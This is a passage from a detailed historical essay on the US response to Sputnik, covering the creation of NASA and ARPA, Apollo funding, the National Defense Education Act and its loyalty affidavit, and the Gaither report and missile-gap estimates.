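Many scientists also objected to leaving space with the Defense Department. According to NASA, Killian told Eisenhower in a memorandum of 30 December 1957 that they feared military control would limit research to military purposes and make everything the United States did in space look military. He suggested either a central defence laboratory with a broad charter, modelled on Los Alamos, or a larger role for the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a civilian body that had studied flight since the First World War.

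The President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), which Killian led, set up a panel under the physicist Edward Purcell to compare options for running the space programme. One member, Paul Johnston, summarised them on 21 February. He thought a new agency would take too long to build. The Atomic Energy Commission had supporters in Congress but no experience of space. ARPA would need little new legislation, but its secrecy would hinder international science. Johnston considered space a logical extension of NACA's work. On 5 March Killian and two other officials recommended NACA to Eisenhower, who agreed at once. According to NASA's *65 Years Ago*, he believed a civilian agency would do better than the armed services, whose rivalry had already failed to produce a satellite.

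On 26 March, Eisenhower published *Introduction to Outer Space*, a pamphlet setting out PSAC's case for space exploration to the general public. The scientists gave four reasons to go: the human urge to explore, defence, national prestige, and the chance to make new observations. Exploration and new observations would have been good reasons even if the Soviets had been behind, but prestige depended much more on who was ahead. On defence, the scientists played down ideas such as satellite bombers and bases on the Moon, and concluded that the Earth was still "the best weapons carrier". They gave no dates for future missions, but sorted them into "early", "later", "still later" and "much later still".

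Eisenhower sent Congress his proposal for a civilian agency on 2 April, and both houses had bills by the middle of the month. James Doolittle, NACA's chairman, told a House committee in May that an early Moon shot would be a "stunt" and that Soviet firsts should not divert the United States from its own goals. Ten days later the Soviets launched Sputnik 3, the 1,330-kilogram laboratory that Korolev had postponed in 1956. Its size strengthened the argument for passing a bill quickly.

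The sharpest objection within the administration came from Roy Johnson, who first saw the bill a day before it went to Congress. One clause seemed to leave military space work partly to the new agency's discretion, and he told the House committee that this could be disastrous. He said the Defense Department should not have to justify itself to civilians if it wanted to put a man in space. He worried that civilians would be slower to notice how an enemy might use a discovery as a weapon. York also argued, more gently, that ARPA should remain free to do research with no obvious military use.

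Roy Johnson won the change he wanted but lost standing in the White House. The final law made the Defense Department responsible for space work connected with weapons, military operations and national defence, including the research this required. The remaining dispute was over a board to set space policy. Eisenhower thought the Senate's version would weaken the presidency, until Lyndon Johnson suggested on 7 July that the president chair the board. Eisenhower signed the National Aeronautics and Space Act on 29 July 1958.

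In the National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958, Congress declared that American activities in space should serve "peaceful purposes for the benefit of all mankind". NASA's objectives included cooperating with other nations and preserving the role of the United States "as a leader" in aeronautical and space science and technology, and in their peaceful uses. The wording on leadership was modest, since Congress did not tell NASA to be the only leader, to be first at anything, or to catch up with the Soviet Union. The Act therefore allowed either a race or a joint programme, and later presidents tried both. It also left military space programmes intact, so the promise of peaceful purposes described only the civilian half of the American effort.

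### How ARPA lost space

NASA opened on 1 October 1958 with about $340 million and 8,240 staff, 8,000 of them from NACA by NASA's count. Eisenhower transferred ARPA's scientific satellites to it the same day. When he approved ARPA's first space projects in March, he had warned that a civilian agency might take them over. The projects included three lunar probes, although in February he had told Republican leaders that he would rather have a good Redstone missile than hit the Moon, because "we didn't have any enemies on the moon". After Knowland pointed out the prestige of getting there first, Eisenhower said work could go ahead if an existing rocket could do it. ARPA launched the first probe on 17 August, and the rocket exploded after 77 seconds.

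ARPA kept its military satellites for another year. Johnson was convinced that the country was in a contest for survival, and two of his technical staff had written him a paper calling for a "strategic space force" with orbiting weapons and a base on the Moon. But ARPA often restrained the services, which had written requirements for almost every kind of spacecraft. It refused to consider missions to other planets and would not start lunar projects for the services before the late 1960s.

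ARPA's most openly competitive project was SCORE, which put a nearly empty Atlas missile into orbit in December 1958. The missile weighed about 9,000 pounds and carried a 100-pound communications package, so the agency could claim a satellite as heavy as the large Sputniks. Eisenhower insisted on secrecy in case the launch failed, and only 88 people knew about the plan. From orbit, the satellite broadcast his recorded Christmas message. York disliked the project from the start because he expected people to notice that the giant satellite was an empty shell.

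Johnson's budget soon fell short of his plans. His staff first estimated that a full programme would cost $2.5 billion, then cut this to about $1 billion. He asked for $738 million for fiscal 1960 and received $455 million, including $307 million for space. Early in 1959 York became director of defense research and engineering, a post Congress had created in the reforms Eisenhower sought after Sputnik. This put him above Johnson, his former boss. York thought military satellites belonged with the services that would use them, and the rest of space belonged with NASA.

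On 18 September 1959 McElroy gave reconnaissance and missile-warning satellites to the Air Force, navigation satellites to the Navy and communications satellites to the Army. York decided to transfer the Saturn, a very large rocket that von Braun's team was developing for ARPA, to NASA because he saw no military need for it. Johnson and von Braun appealed to the press, asking for an extra $100 million to bring Saturn forward by two years, but they lost. Johnson left ARPA in November. By fiscal 1961 the agency's budget had fallen to just over $200 million.

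Most of that fall came from moving projects to other budgets, so it does not show that the government had lost interest in them. In an interview that Van Atta quotes, York later said that losing space "left room for all the other things" ARPA went on to do, including the Internet. In 1962 ARPA opened an office for information processing under J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who wanted people to work with computers interactively. Its projects included the ARPANET, a forerunner of the Internet. The alarm of October 1957 had helped create an agency that could take up such work five years later, although nobody at the time had feared a Soviet lead in computer networks.

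### The turn to missile defence

After ARPA lost its space work, missile defence became its largest programme. McElroy had assigned it to the agency mainly to stop the Army and the Air Force from building competing systems. The Army's Nike-Zeus, which was already in development, accounted for $57.7 million of the $157.4 million in ARPA's 1959 request. Johnson returned Nike-Zeus to the Army because he did not want a research agency managing hardware production. That left about $100 million for longer-term research, called Project Defender. The agency requested $128 million for the project the following year.

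The researchers had to find a way to tell a warhead from decoys. An attacker can release light decoys alongside a warhead, and in space they all travel at the same speed. In the atmosphere, air resistance slows the decoys more than the heavy warhead. A defender could use radar to track every object and a computer to compare how quickly each one slowed, then fire at the one that slowed least. York told Congress that all this had to happen in about a minute, too fast for people to make the decisions. ARPA paid for new radars, for computing, and for research on lasers and very fast interceptors. In 1959 it also invited 48 organisations to look twenty years ahead for unorthodox defences. It received 30 proposals and paid for 12 studies at an average cost of $135,000.

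Several government advisers doubted that missile defence would work well enough. A PSAC panel under the physicist William Bradley told Killian in April 1958 that there were many reasons to question its "ultimate utility". Decoys were cheap, and an attacker could send more warheads than the defender could shoot down. By 1959, ARPA officials were also saying that a defence would ruin the country if it cost a million dollars to counter every hundred dollars the enemy spent.

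Missile defence could reduce some risks and increase others. A working shield would save lives in a war, whichever side had more missiles, and it might protect a city from a single missile launched by mistake. But a country that could block retaliation might be more willing to strike first, and its rival would have reason to build more missiles to get through. According to Van Atta, Defender's researchers also studied how American missiles could penetrate a Soviet shield. Some of what ARPA learned about warheads and decoys was useful for both attack and defence. In 1967 John Foster, who then held York's old post, required ARPA to give the programme to the Army.

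### The decision to go to the Moon

Sputnik did not lead directly to Apollo, the programme that landed Americans on the Moon in July 1969. Eisenhower approved Project Mercury, NASA's plan to put a single astronaut into orbit, but refused to commit the country to anything larger. In December 1960 a panel of his science advisers estimated that a Moon landing would cost $26 billion to $38 billion. When someone at the meeting compared the voyage to Columbus's, Eisenhower replied that he was "not about to hock his jewels", as Queen Isabella had supposedly offered to do. In his last budget message he said further tests were needed to show whether there was a valid scientific reason to send people into space after Mercury.

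During the 1960 campaign, John Kennedy had criticised Eisenhower's record in space, but he did not hurry to change the policy. In March 1961 he gave NASA more money for large rockets and postponed a decision on the Apollo spacecraft. On 12 April the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth. Five days later, Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs, where Fidel Castro's army soon defeated them.

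On 20 April Kennedy sent Lyndon Johnson, now his vice-president, a one-page memorandum asking whether the United States could beat the Soviets with a laboratory in space, a trip around the Moon or a landing there, or whether any other programme "promises dramatic results in which we could win". He also asked about the cost and whether people were working on existing programmes 24 hours a day, but not what scientists would learn. Von Braun and others advised that a landing was the best choice because neither country had the rocket for it, so the existing Soviet lead would count for less. On 8 May James Webb, the head of NASA, and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, recommended a landing mainly for national prestige. Kennedy announced the goal to Congress on 25 May and asked for an extra $7 billion to $9 billion over five years.

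Apollo was a competitive programme on almost any reading of the test. Kennedy chose the goal because the United States had a good chance of reaching it first, and he would have had little need for it if an American had been the first person in space. Alan Shepard could have made a short flight into space before Gagarin if von Braun's team had not insisted on another test flight of the rocket in March. In November 1962, when Webb argued that Apollo should be one of several priorities, Kennedy told him in a recorded meeting that he was "not that interested in space" and that the cost made sense only as a way of beating the Soviets.

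Sputnik had still made Apollo possible. Kennedy could order a Moon landing because NASA already existed and had von Braun's team and the Saturn rocket. But Eisenhower had nearly all of this in 1960 and refused to back one. It took Gagarin's flight, the failed Bay of Pigs invasion and a new president to make the landing a national commitment.

Kennedy also tried to end the race he had started. When he met Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, in Vienna in June 1961, he suggested a joint flight to the Moon, and Khrushchev declined. On 20 September 1963 he made the proposal publicly at the United Nations, asking why the first flight to the Moon should be "a matter of national competition". Relations had improved since the Cuban missile crisis, and the two countries had just signed a limited test ban. Kennedy also had a domestic reason, because Apollo was becoming expensive and Congress was trimming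 NASA's budget. The motives are hard to separate, but he meant the proposal seriously enough to order Webb on 12 November to prepare practical proposals for cooperation.

Kennedy died ten days later. Congress then barred NASA from spending its appropriation on a joint landing without congressional consent, and the Soviets never accepted the offer. Many members of Congress had voted for Apollo to beat the Soviet Union, and sharing the flight would have removed their reason for supporting it. Under the Space Act's promise of cooperation, a president could propose a joint mission, but he still needed votes in Congress to carry it out.

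### How long the money lasted

The federal budget's historical tables show how NASA's spending rose and fell. The figures below are for fiscal years, which then ran from July to June, and are not adjusted for inflation.

| Fiscal year | NASA spending ($ million) | Share of federal spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 145 | 0.2% |
| 1960 | 401 | 0.4% |
| 1961 | 744 | 0.8% |
| 1962 | 1,257 | 1.2% |
| 1963 | 2,552 | 2.3% |
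| 1964 | 4,171 | 3.5% |
| 1965 | 5,092 | 4.3% |
| 1966 | 5,933 | 4.4% |
| 1967 | 5,425 | 3.4% |
| 1968 | 4,722 | 2.7% |
| 1969 | 4,251 | 2.3% |
| 1970 | 3,752 | 1.9% |
| 1971 | 3,382 | 1.6% |
| 1972 | 3,423 | 1.5% |

NASA's share of federal spending stayed below 1 percent between Sputnik and Gagarin's flight. The very large sums came after Kennedy decided to send astronauts to the Moon, and they lasted only a few years. NASA's share passed 3 percent in 1964 and fell below it in 1968, a year before the first landing.

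Part of that decline after the mid-1960s would have happened even if enthusiasm had lasted, because engineers spend most of the money on a new rocket and spacecraft before the first crew flies. The Vietnam War and new social programmes were also competing for funds. But a government that still wanted to lead in space could have started another large project as Apollo's costs declined. NASA proposed space stations and a flight to Mars, but Richard Nixon, who became president in 1969, turned down both. NASA cancelled the last three planned landings in 1970, and the final Apollo crew came home in December 1972. By then the United States had plainly won the race to the Moon, and the argument that had justified the spending no longer applied.

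The race sustained an exceptional effort for less than a decade, and only because a second shock renewed it. Federal research as a whole followed a similar course, growing faster and for longer after Sputnik than during the Second World War or the Korean War, then levelling off in the mid-1960s. The institutions outlasted the surge. NASA's share of federal spending was still larger in 1972 than in 1962. ARPA's budget rose to nearly $300 million in the mid-1960s and settled at a little over $200 million, which bought less each year as prices rose. In 1972 the Defense Department made ARPA a separate defence agency and renamed it DARPA.

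### What the Moon programme did for the economy

Apollo's benefit to industry, which supporters often cite to defend its cost, is hard to show because NASA gave contracts to places that already had skilled engineers and strong companies, and that might have grown anyway. To address this problem in *Moonshot: Public R&D and Growth*, the economists Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley used declassified CIA assessments to identify the technologies in the Soviet space programme, then looked for American places whose inventors had been patenting similar technologies before the space race began. These places were well suited to space work for reasons unrelated to NASA, and they stood to gain when the government decided to match the Soviets. The economists compared how space-related manufacturing developed there and elsewhere, before and after the race started.

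They found that NASA's spending increased output, employment and investment in those industries. Workers moved to the favoured places, so some of the local gains could have come at the expense of other towns, but the researchers estimate that migration did not create a gap between the local and national effects. The gains were only about as large as those economists find for other kinds of government spending, including spending unrelated to research.

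The study covers manufacturing in space-related industries, so it would miss some benefits that appeared much later or in other parts of the economy, such as better weather forecasts from satellites. Its results still weaken the claim that a technological race pays for itself through unusually fast growth. On this evidence, a less glamorous programme could have boosted manufacturing by a similar amount, and Congress would have had to judge Apollo by Kennedy's goal of reaching the Moon first.

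## The National Defense Education Act and the training of scientists

Five weeks after he signed the Space Act, Eisenhower signed the *National Defense Education Act of 1958* (NDEA), which funded education. In it, Congress declared that a "present emergency" called for more educational opportunities, and that the country's security required the fullest development of young people's skills. Some of its sponsors had been trying to get federal money for education for years, and they got the votes because of Sputnik.

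### An old bill with a new name

The Senate had passed bills for federal aid to education in each of the three previous Congresses, but all had died in the House. On the day of the launch, Stewart McClure, the chief clerk of the Senate's education committee, wrote a memorandum reminding his chairman, Lister Hill of Alabama, of this. This account comes from the Senate's own history, quoted in STS Infrastructures' *Sputnik Spurs Passage of National Defense Education Act* (2021). McClure suggested promoting an education bill as a defence measure, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, and Hill and Representative Carl Elliott, also of Alabama, gave the bill its new name.

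A former member of Elliott's staff says in WHYY's *Why Sputnik's signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms* that Elliott went to Congress to create college scholarships, because he wanted other students to have an easier time than he had. His earlier bills had stalled. *Knowledgeable Human Capital and Education in the Eisenhower Administration* points out that Eisenhower's officials were already working on the supply of trained people and on equal access to education.

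Disputes over race, religion and states' rights had obstructed federal aid to schools. After the Supreme Court ruled against segregated public schools in 1954, Adam Clayton Powell, a Black congressman from Harlem, proposed to withhold federal money from schools that stayed segregated. In 1956 the House added his amendment to a school-construction bill and then voted the bill down. Catholics wanted a share of any aid for church schools, which many Protestants opposed. Many members of both parties also feared that federal money would bring federal control over what children learned.

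The drafters of the NDEA avoided each dispute. They barred federal officials from controlling any school's curriculum, administration or staff, and attached no conditions about segregation. *National Defense Education Act Includes Loyalty Oath*, from Today in Civil Liberties History, also mentions a "bar to civil rights enforcement" in its headline, and the ban on federal control is the closest clause to such a bar. Public schools could receive grants for equipment, while private schools, including church schools, could receive only loans.

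FEE, a free-market group that opposes federal aid, cites senators who remarked on the bill's "unbelievable remoteness from national defense considerations" and members of Congress who saw that defence was only a "sales argument". FEE has an interest in making the defence argument look like a pretext, but McClure, who supported federal aid, had suggested the argument for much the same reason, that it would help win support.

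*H.R. 13247*, the version of the bill that a House committee reported in July 1958, included a title for the scholarships Elliott wanted. The final Act offered undergraduates loans instead.

### Two to three times as many scientists

Supporters of the Act also said that the Soviet Union was training two to three times as many scientists and engineers each year as the United States. In a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the historian of physics David Kaiser (2020) traced the figure to Nicholas DeWitt at Harvard and Alexander Korol at MIT, two émigrés who had trained as engineers in the early Soviet Union. The CIA secretly paid for part of their research, although they published it openly. DeWitt's first study came out in 1955, and officials were quoting the ratio well before Sputnik.

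The ratio came from combining two comparisons. Counting part-time and correspondence students, the Soviet Union had about three students in higher education for every four in the United States. But nearly three-quarters of the Soviet students were in technical fields, against about a quarter of the Americans. Three-quarters of three is 2.25 and a quarter of four is one, so the Soviet Union had a little over two technical students for every one in the United States.

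DeWitt and Korol both warned against using their numbers this way. Many Soviet engineers went into administration, and their training was very narrow. Nonferrous metallurgy alone was split into eleven majors. Many students held full-time jobs and studied by correspondence, up to a third of all students at first and more than half by 1960, and some of their courses had 80 students to one instructor. Korol refused to print Soviet and American enrolments side by side, in case readers drew "unwarranted implications".

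The categories were a larger problem. Newspapers described the figures as covering engineering and applied science, but DeWitt's columns also included agriculture and health fields, such as agronomy, nursing and dentistry, and left out physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics. When Kaiser removed agriculture and health and added the natural sciences and mathematics, the totals for the two countries were almost equal, even with the correspondence students included. A combined total could still hide a Soviet lead in engineering, which mattered for building missiles, but it does not support the claim that the Soviets were training two or three times as many scientists.

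Few people checked this, though anyone with a library card could have. Hans Bethe, a leading nuclear physicist, used the ratio in radio talks after Sputnik, even though he had pencilled questions in the margin of his script about how anyone had worked it out. The director of the American Institute of Physics told colleagues that Sputnik was an "almost unprecedented opportunity" to influence the public. Kaiser also reads the notes of a White House meeting that autumn as evidence that Rabi, or some of his colleagues, doubted there was a gap but wanted to use Sputnik to get more physicists trained. Rigden gives a more flattering account, in which Rabi warned that the Soviets could overtake the United States. The two accounts could both be right, since Rabi could have feared the trend without believing the current figures.

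Barbara Clowse, who wrote the first detailed history of the Act, concluded that its supporters were "willing to strain the evidence to establish a new policy". Repeating the ratio helped their case more than checking it would have. By 1959 American scientists were visiting Soviet laboratories. Those whom Time interviewed that autumn, a year after the Act passed, called Soviet science very good in spots but "never overwhelming".

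### What Congress authorised

The Act had ten titles, eight of which funded particular programmes. The table totals the sums authorised for fiscal years 1959 to 1962. These sums are ceilings. Congress still had to vote the money each year, so actual spending could be lower.

| Title | Purpose | Authorised, 1959–62 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| II | Loans to college students | 295, plus up to 25 in loans to colleges |
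| III | School equipment and supervision in science, mathematics and modern languages | 300 |
| IV | Graduate fellowships | No fixed sum; 5,500 fellowships |
| V | Testing, guidance and the training of counsellors | 88 |
| VI | Language and area studies | Up to 61 |
| VII | Research on television and film in teaching | 18 |
| VIII | Vocational training for technicians | 60 |
| IX | A service to index and translate scientific papers | No fixed sum |

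The sums stated in the Act come to $847 million. The fellowships could have added about $78 million, not counting allowances for dependants, which would bring the total close to the $1 billion historians usually give. The average per year over the four years was less than half of what Congress gave ARPA for fiscal 1959.

Under Title II, a student in financial need could borrow up to $1,000 a year and $5,000 in all. Interest was 3 percent and started when repayment did, a year after the student left college. A borrower who taught in a public school could have 10 percent of the debt cancelled for each year of teaching, up to half the total. The college had to contribute at least one dollar toward the loans for every nine from the government. Title III paid half the cost of laboratory and other equipment for public schools, but did not cover textbooks.

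The graduate fellowships were less closely tied to defence than their name, "National Defense Fellowships", suggests. Congress named no subjects, so a historian or a philosopher could qualify. It required the money to go to new or expanded graduate programmes, asked for these to be spread more widely around the country, and gave preference to people who wanted to teach in colleges. Each fellow received $2,000 in the first year, rising to $2,400 in the third, and the university received up to $2,500 a year per fellow.

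Title V paid for tests to find able pupils and for counsellors to steer them towards college. Title VI paid up to half the cost of university centres for languages that the government or business needed and few colleges taught. The centres could also teach the history, politics, economics and anthropology of the places where people spoke these languages. The vocational title had the most explicit military condition, since it was for technicians "in fields necessary for the national defense".

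Under the Act, any full-time student in need could apply for aid. Colleges had to give "special consideration" to strong students in science, mathematics, engineering or languages, and to future schoolteachers. The Act's text does not support Kaiser's claims that it reserved all its aid for defence fields, including languages and area studies, and that undergraduates had to study science, engineering or mathematics to benefit.

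### The disclaimer affidavit

Labelling the Act a defence measure helped bring in a loyalty test. Senator Karl Mundt added it to the bill in the Senate, and his colleagues accepted it without debate. Anyone who received money under the Act had to swear allegiance to the United States. They also had to sign an affidavit that they did not believe in the violent or illegal overthrow of the government, and did not belong to or support any organisation that did.

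Few colleges minded the oath, but many objected to the affidavit, because it asked about beliefs and singled out students as suspects. Nathan Pusey, the president of Harvard, called it "misguided, discriminatory, superfluous, ineffective, futile". Time reported his remark when Harvard, Yale and Oberlin left the loan programme and gave up about $476,000. The Harvard Crimson's *Corporation Vote Rejects NDEA Student Loan* (1959) listed ten colleges that had refused the money by that November, including Princeton, Amherst and Swarthmore. In the end, 32 colleges stayed out and 166 others took part under protest. Vassar College's *March 18, 1960* (1960) reports 153 withdrawals, which may include colleges that only protested.

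Eisenhower supported repealing the affidavit, and so did John Kennedy, who led two attempts in the Senate that failed to become law. Kennedy signed a repeal as president in October 1962. Congress kept the oath but replaced the affidavit with criminal penalties for members of subversive organisations who took the loans, according to The Harvard Crimson's *House Repeals NDEA Affidavit* (1962). Yale immediately rejoined the loan program and asked for almost $900,000, as Paisner (1962) reported in *Yale Decides to Rejoin NDEA Loan Program*.

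Such tests predated Sputnik. According to Physics Today's *Loyalty Affidavit* (1962), the National Science Foundation (NSF), the government's main civilian sponsor of basic research, had required similar affidavits since 1950, and the repeal also covered its fellowships. But the dispute did show a drawback of presenting student aid as national defence, which made it harder to explain why a borrower's politics should not concern the government.

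### The rise and fall of physics

The NSF grew faster than the education programmes. Its appropriation rose from about $40 million in fiscal 1958 to about $134 million the next year, and approached $500 million by 1968. American universities awarded about 9,000 doctorates in all subjects in 1958 and nearly 30,000 in 1970.

Physics had been growing since the war. Kaiser cites the historian Paul Forman, who found that funding for basic research in physics rose 25-fold over fifteen years, starting just before the Second World War. In 1954 the military and the Atomic Energy Commission supplied 98 percent of the money for basic physics research in universities. The number of new doctorates in physics levelled off in the early 1950s, then climbed steeply again after Sputnik. The number of departments offering the degree doubled between Sputnik and the peak around 1970. Population growth does not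 explain the rise, because people in their late twenties, the usual age for doctoral students, were a shrinking share of the population.

The search for talent overlooked many people. Women's share of bachelor's degrees in physics fell from about 16 percent in the 1930s to about 4 percent in the decades after the war, and their share of doctorates fell from about 4 percent to 2 percent. One advertisement for a physics instructor at the US Naval Academy limited applicants to white male citizens.

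Until the mid-1960s, the American Institute of Physics' placement service listed more jobs than there were physicists looking for them. In 1971 more than 1,000 people registered for 53 jobs. The service did not list every vacancy, but it included jobs at universities, government laboratories and companies, so the collapse in job openings was real.

Several causes combined. The government ended draft deferments for graduate students during the Vietnam War. The Defense Department's own auditors decided in 1969 that basic research had been a poor investment for the military. Campus protesters wanted the military out of universities. Federal deficits led to cuts in defence and education spending.

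Kaiser compares the rise and fall to a speculative bubble, in which hype pushes up a price, other people repeat the hype, and the rising price seems to confirm it. The comparison fits the history of the Soviet ratio well. It is less convincing about the jobs, since for years employers did want more physicists than they could find. But much of that demand depended on federal money, which could fall faster than the number of new graduates. A student who started a doctorate in 1966, when jobs were plentiful, might finish in 1971, when they were scarce.

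As the alarm faded, Congress expanded the NDEA's student loans but let its graduate fellowships end. *Public Law 88-665* (1964) raised the loan ceiling to $163.3 million for fiscal 1965 and $195 million for fiscal 1968, more than double the figure for 1962. According to the U.S. Code, Congress has not authorised any fellowships since fiscal 1973. The loans helped students in every state, which probably protected the loan programme once fewer people worried about Soviet science.

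### Did the Act produce the growth?

College enrolment rose from 3.6 million in 1960 to 7.5 million in 1970. According to the Senate's history, which Time.Graphics reproduces, many of these students could attend only because of NDEA loans. Many borrowers may well have needed the loans, but the enrolment totals don't show how many. Enrolment may also have risen because baby boomers began to reach college age in about 1964 and because full-time students could avoid the draft until the late 1960s.

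Kaiser credits the Act with 7,000 graduate fellowships and support for half a million undergraduates in its first four years. The first figure exceeds the 5,500 fellowships that Title IV allowed, so he may be including the separate awards for language students. Both figures count people who received money, some of whom would have studied anyway.

Two official studies looked for the Act's effects. The National Research Council's *Career Achievements of the NDEA (Title IV) Fellows of 1959-1973* (1977) examined the later careers of the graduate fellows. They already had places in doctoral programmes when they received the awards, so even an impressive record would not show how much the fellowship had added. *The National Defense Education Act of 1958* (Flattau, Bracken and colleagues, 2005), prepared for the White House science office, examined the Act's effect on the country's scientific and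 technical capabilities. It covered four of the Act's ten titles and relied on existing data and historical texts. These sources can document what followed the Act, but it is hard to use them to separate its effect from that of other changes at the time.

Neither study isolates the Act's effect on enrolment, doctorates or later research. To do that, a researcher would need to compare recipients with similar students or colleges that did not get the money. The colleges that refused loans over the affidavit are a poor comparison because they were mostly rich and selective. Universities without fellowships are also a poor comparison, because Congress gave fellowships only to new or growing programmes, which would have grown faster than others even without the money.

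The economic evidence on the space programme is therefore better than the evidence on the NDEA. The Act clearly made it cheaper to attend college and paid for many graduate places, but no one knows how many additional scientists it produced.

### Whether general training was competitive

In *More than science and Sputnik*, the historian Wayne Urban argues that the Act can be understood only in the context of what politicians already wanted. Other historians had shown that scientists were asking for better science education long before 1957. Urban also examines the agendas of the members of Congress and officials who passed the law. Murphey's review of the book highlights their disputes over excellence and equal opportunity, the sciences and other subjects, and private and public schools. DocsTeach, by contrast, presents the Act as a result of growing competition with the Soviet Union in high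 technology.

The contents of the law support Urban's argument. Congress helped future teachers, paid for guidance counsellors, left the fellowships open to every subject, and reserved as many places for the humanities as for science on the Act's advisory committees. But his argument explains the bill's contents, most of which came from its sponsors, better than it explains why the bill passed. Similar proposals had failed for years, but the fear of falling behind helped this one win a majority, and it became law eleven months after Sputnik.

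Most of what the Act funded would have been worth funding even if the Soviets had been behind, so by that test it was not competitive science. A poor student's education was just as valuable whether the Soviets were ahead or behind, and senators had voted for federal aid while Sputnik was still being designed. The best counterargument is that Congress as a whole did not think the aid worth paying for until it believed the country was losing. That is good evidence of Congress's motives, but the test concerns the value of the work. The vocational title comes closest to competitive spending, and some of the science equipment might also qualify, since the House had shown no urgency about it before.

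Little of what the Act funded was risk reduction either. Language and area studies come closest, because officials who understand another country are less likely to misread its intentions in a crisis, though the same knowledge helps an intelligence service choose targets. Physicists could likewise use their training to detect secret nuclear tests or to design smaller warheads. Congress left that choice to graduates and their employers, and the money for physics research came overwhelmingly from agencies responsible for weapons.

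## The missile build-up and the gap that did not exist, 1957 to 1962

On 7 November 1957, the day of Eisenhower's first televised speech about Sputnik, a panel of outside experts told the National Security Council that the United States might soon be unable to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Their work became known as the Gaither report, after H. Rowan Gaither, the lawyer who led the panel until he fell ill in September. The State Department traces the report to a Council meeting on 4 April, six months before Sputnik's launch, at which officials authorised several studies of shelters and civil defence.

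### What the Gaither panel asked for

The Council asked the panel how best to protect civilians. The panel replied that the best protection was to prevent a war, and that this depended on the long-range bombers of Strategic Air Command (SAC). In its report, *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (reprinted in full by Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production in 1976), the panel warned that a surprise attack when tensions were low could destroy most of SAC's bombers on the ground. Soviet bombers were just as exposed, so either country might almost completely disarm the other by striking first. The panel expected the American position to worsen by 1959, when the Soviets might have ICBMs with megaton warheads and the United States would have neither a similar force nor radar that could warn of a missile attack.

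| Measure | Existing plan | What the panel wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas and Titan ICBMs | 80 | 600 |
| Thor and Jupiter intermediate-range missiles | 60 | 240 |
| Polaris missile submarines | 6 by 1965 | About three times as many, with the first ready at least a year sooner |
| SAC bombers | Exposed to surprise attack | Perhaps 500 ready to take off within the warning time, spread over more bases |
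| Fallout shelters | No significant protection | A nationwide programme |

The measures to strengthen the bombers and missiles would cost $19 billion over five years. Protecting civilians with fallout shelters, better air defences and missile defences for cities would cost another $25 billion. Both sums would come on top of a defence budget of $38 billion a year. The panel thought existing taxes would just about cover the $19 billion, but that the whole programme would require higher taxes.

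Most of the civilian money was for shelters. The panel estimated that shelters for everyone would cost about $25 billion and prevent nearly half the casualties in a medium-sized attack. Leo Hoegh, the head of civil defence, put the cost at $22.5 billion when he supported the idea in January 1958. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 351st Meeting of the National Security Council*, he argued that shelters would help deter the Soviets by showing them that the United States could survive an attack and was therefore ready to retaliate.

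Eisenhower did not build the fallout shelters on the panel's list, and Kennedy later failed to get large sums for them from Congress. Yet they were the clearest way on the list to reduce risk, since fallout would be equally deadly whichever country had more missiles. Shelters were expensive, and critics thought that building them would look like preparing to fight a nuclear war, which might have alarmed the Soviets. The government increased its missile forces but left out the measure that would have protected the most people if deterrence failed.

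The report was secret, but news of it soon got out. On 25 November, the day Lyndon Johnson opened his hearings, the White House confirmed that the panel existed. The *New York Times* reported that the panel had called for a vast network of shelters, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Attack Defences*. The government did not release the text until 1973, so for years the public knew of the panel's alarm but could not examine its evidence. One strategic expert quoted by the Joint Committee on Defense Production credited the panel with the first warning of a "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in ICBMs.

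*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, an essay by Bird and Bird published by the CIA, describes how officials leaked selected intelligence and how politicians and the press exaggerated Soviet claims. The Gaither leak gave Eisenhower's critics support from his own advisers, and he could not fully answer those critics without revealing the U-2 flights. It is hard to say how many minds the leak changed, because polls suggest about half of Americans already thought the Soviets were ahead in rockets.

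### Which missiles the government hurried

Most of the weapons in the Gaither report were already in development. Bird and Bird count about a dozen strategic weapons programmes that the government started or accelerated after the Soviet successes of 1957, but the Joint Committee found that the report itself had little immediate effect beyond a slight rise in defence spending. Both accounts can be true because the armed services and Congress were pressing for missiles before most of them could have read the report.

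Some of the programmes duplicated one another. The Air Force was developing both Atlas and Titan, partly to have a second ICBM if the first failed. The Air Force's Thor and the Army's Jupiter had nearly the same range, and McElroy ordered both into production in November 1957. Killian's missile panel advised the government in February 1958 to keep Thor and end Jupiter, according to a memorandum by the President's Science Advisory Committee (1959) on its own work, but the government deployed both.

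The same scientists had told Eisenhower on 28 December 1957, less than three months after Sputnik and three weeks after Vanguard exploded, that American missile development was technically satisfactory. They had some of the best access to the programmes and saw no technical emergency. They were more interested in making the missiles harder to destroy. They pressed for solid fuel, and in April 1959 they backed a version of Titan that crews could keep fuelled and fire from inside a silo. They also wanted radar that could warn of a missile attack sooner.

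In February 1959 their panel on missile defence, the problem ARPA was working on, concluded that dispersal, concealment, quick reaction and hardening would protect American forces more cheaply and reliably before 1965 than trying to shoot down missiles. Hardening means building a base to withstand a nearby explosion.

The Gaither panel's $19 billion programme included both risk reduction and competition with the Soviet Union. Keeping bombers on alert was risk reduction, because Soviet bombers could already destroy them on the ground, and that danger didn't depend on who was ahead. The request for 600 ICBMs instead of 80 was competitive, because the panel wanted them "to match Russia's expected early ICBM capability".

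### What analysts predicted and what the Soviets built

In December 1957, American intelligence analysts predicted that the Soviets would have up to ten prototype ICBMs ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959. By August 1958, they thought the Soviets could have 100 in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later. Later estimates were lower but still far too high. The figures in the table come from *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a history that two CIA analysts wrote in the early 1970s and the agency later declassified. The table counts launchers, because a missile without one was no immediate threat.

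| Date | Forecast of February 1960 | Air Force, February 1960 | Forecast of June 1961 | Army and Navy, June 1961 | Air Force, June 1961 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | – | – | – | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | "A few" | At least 120 | 4 |
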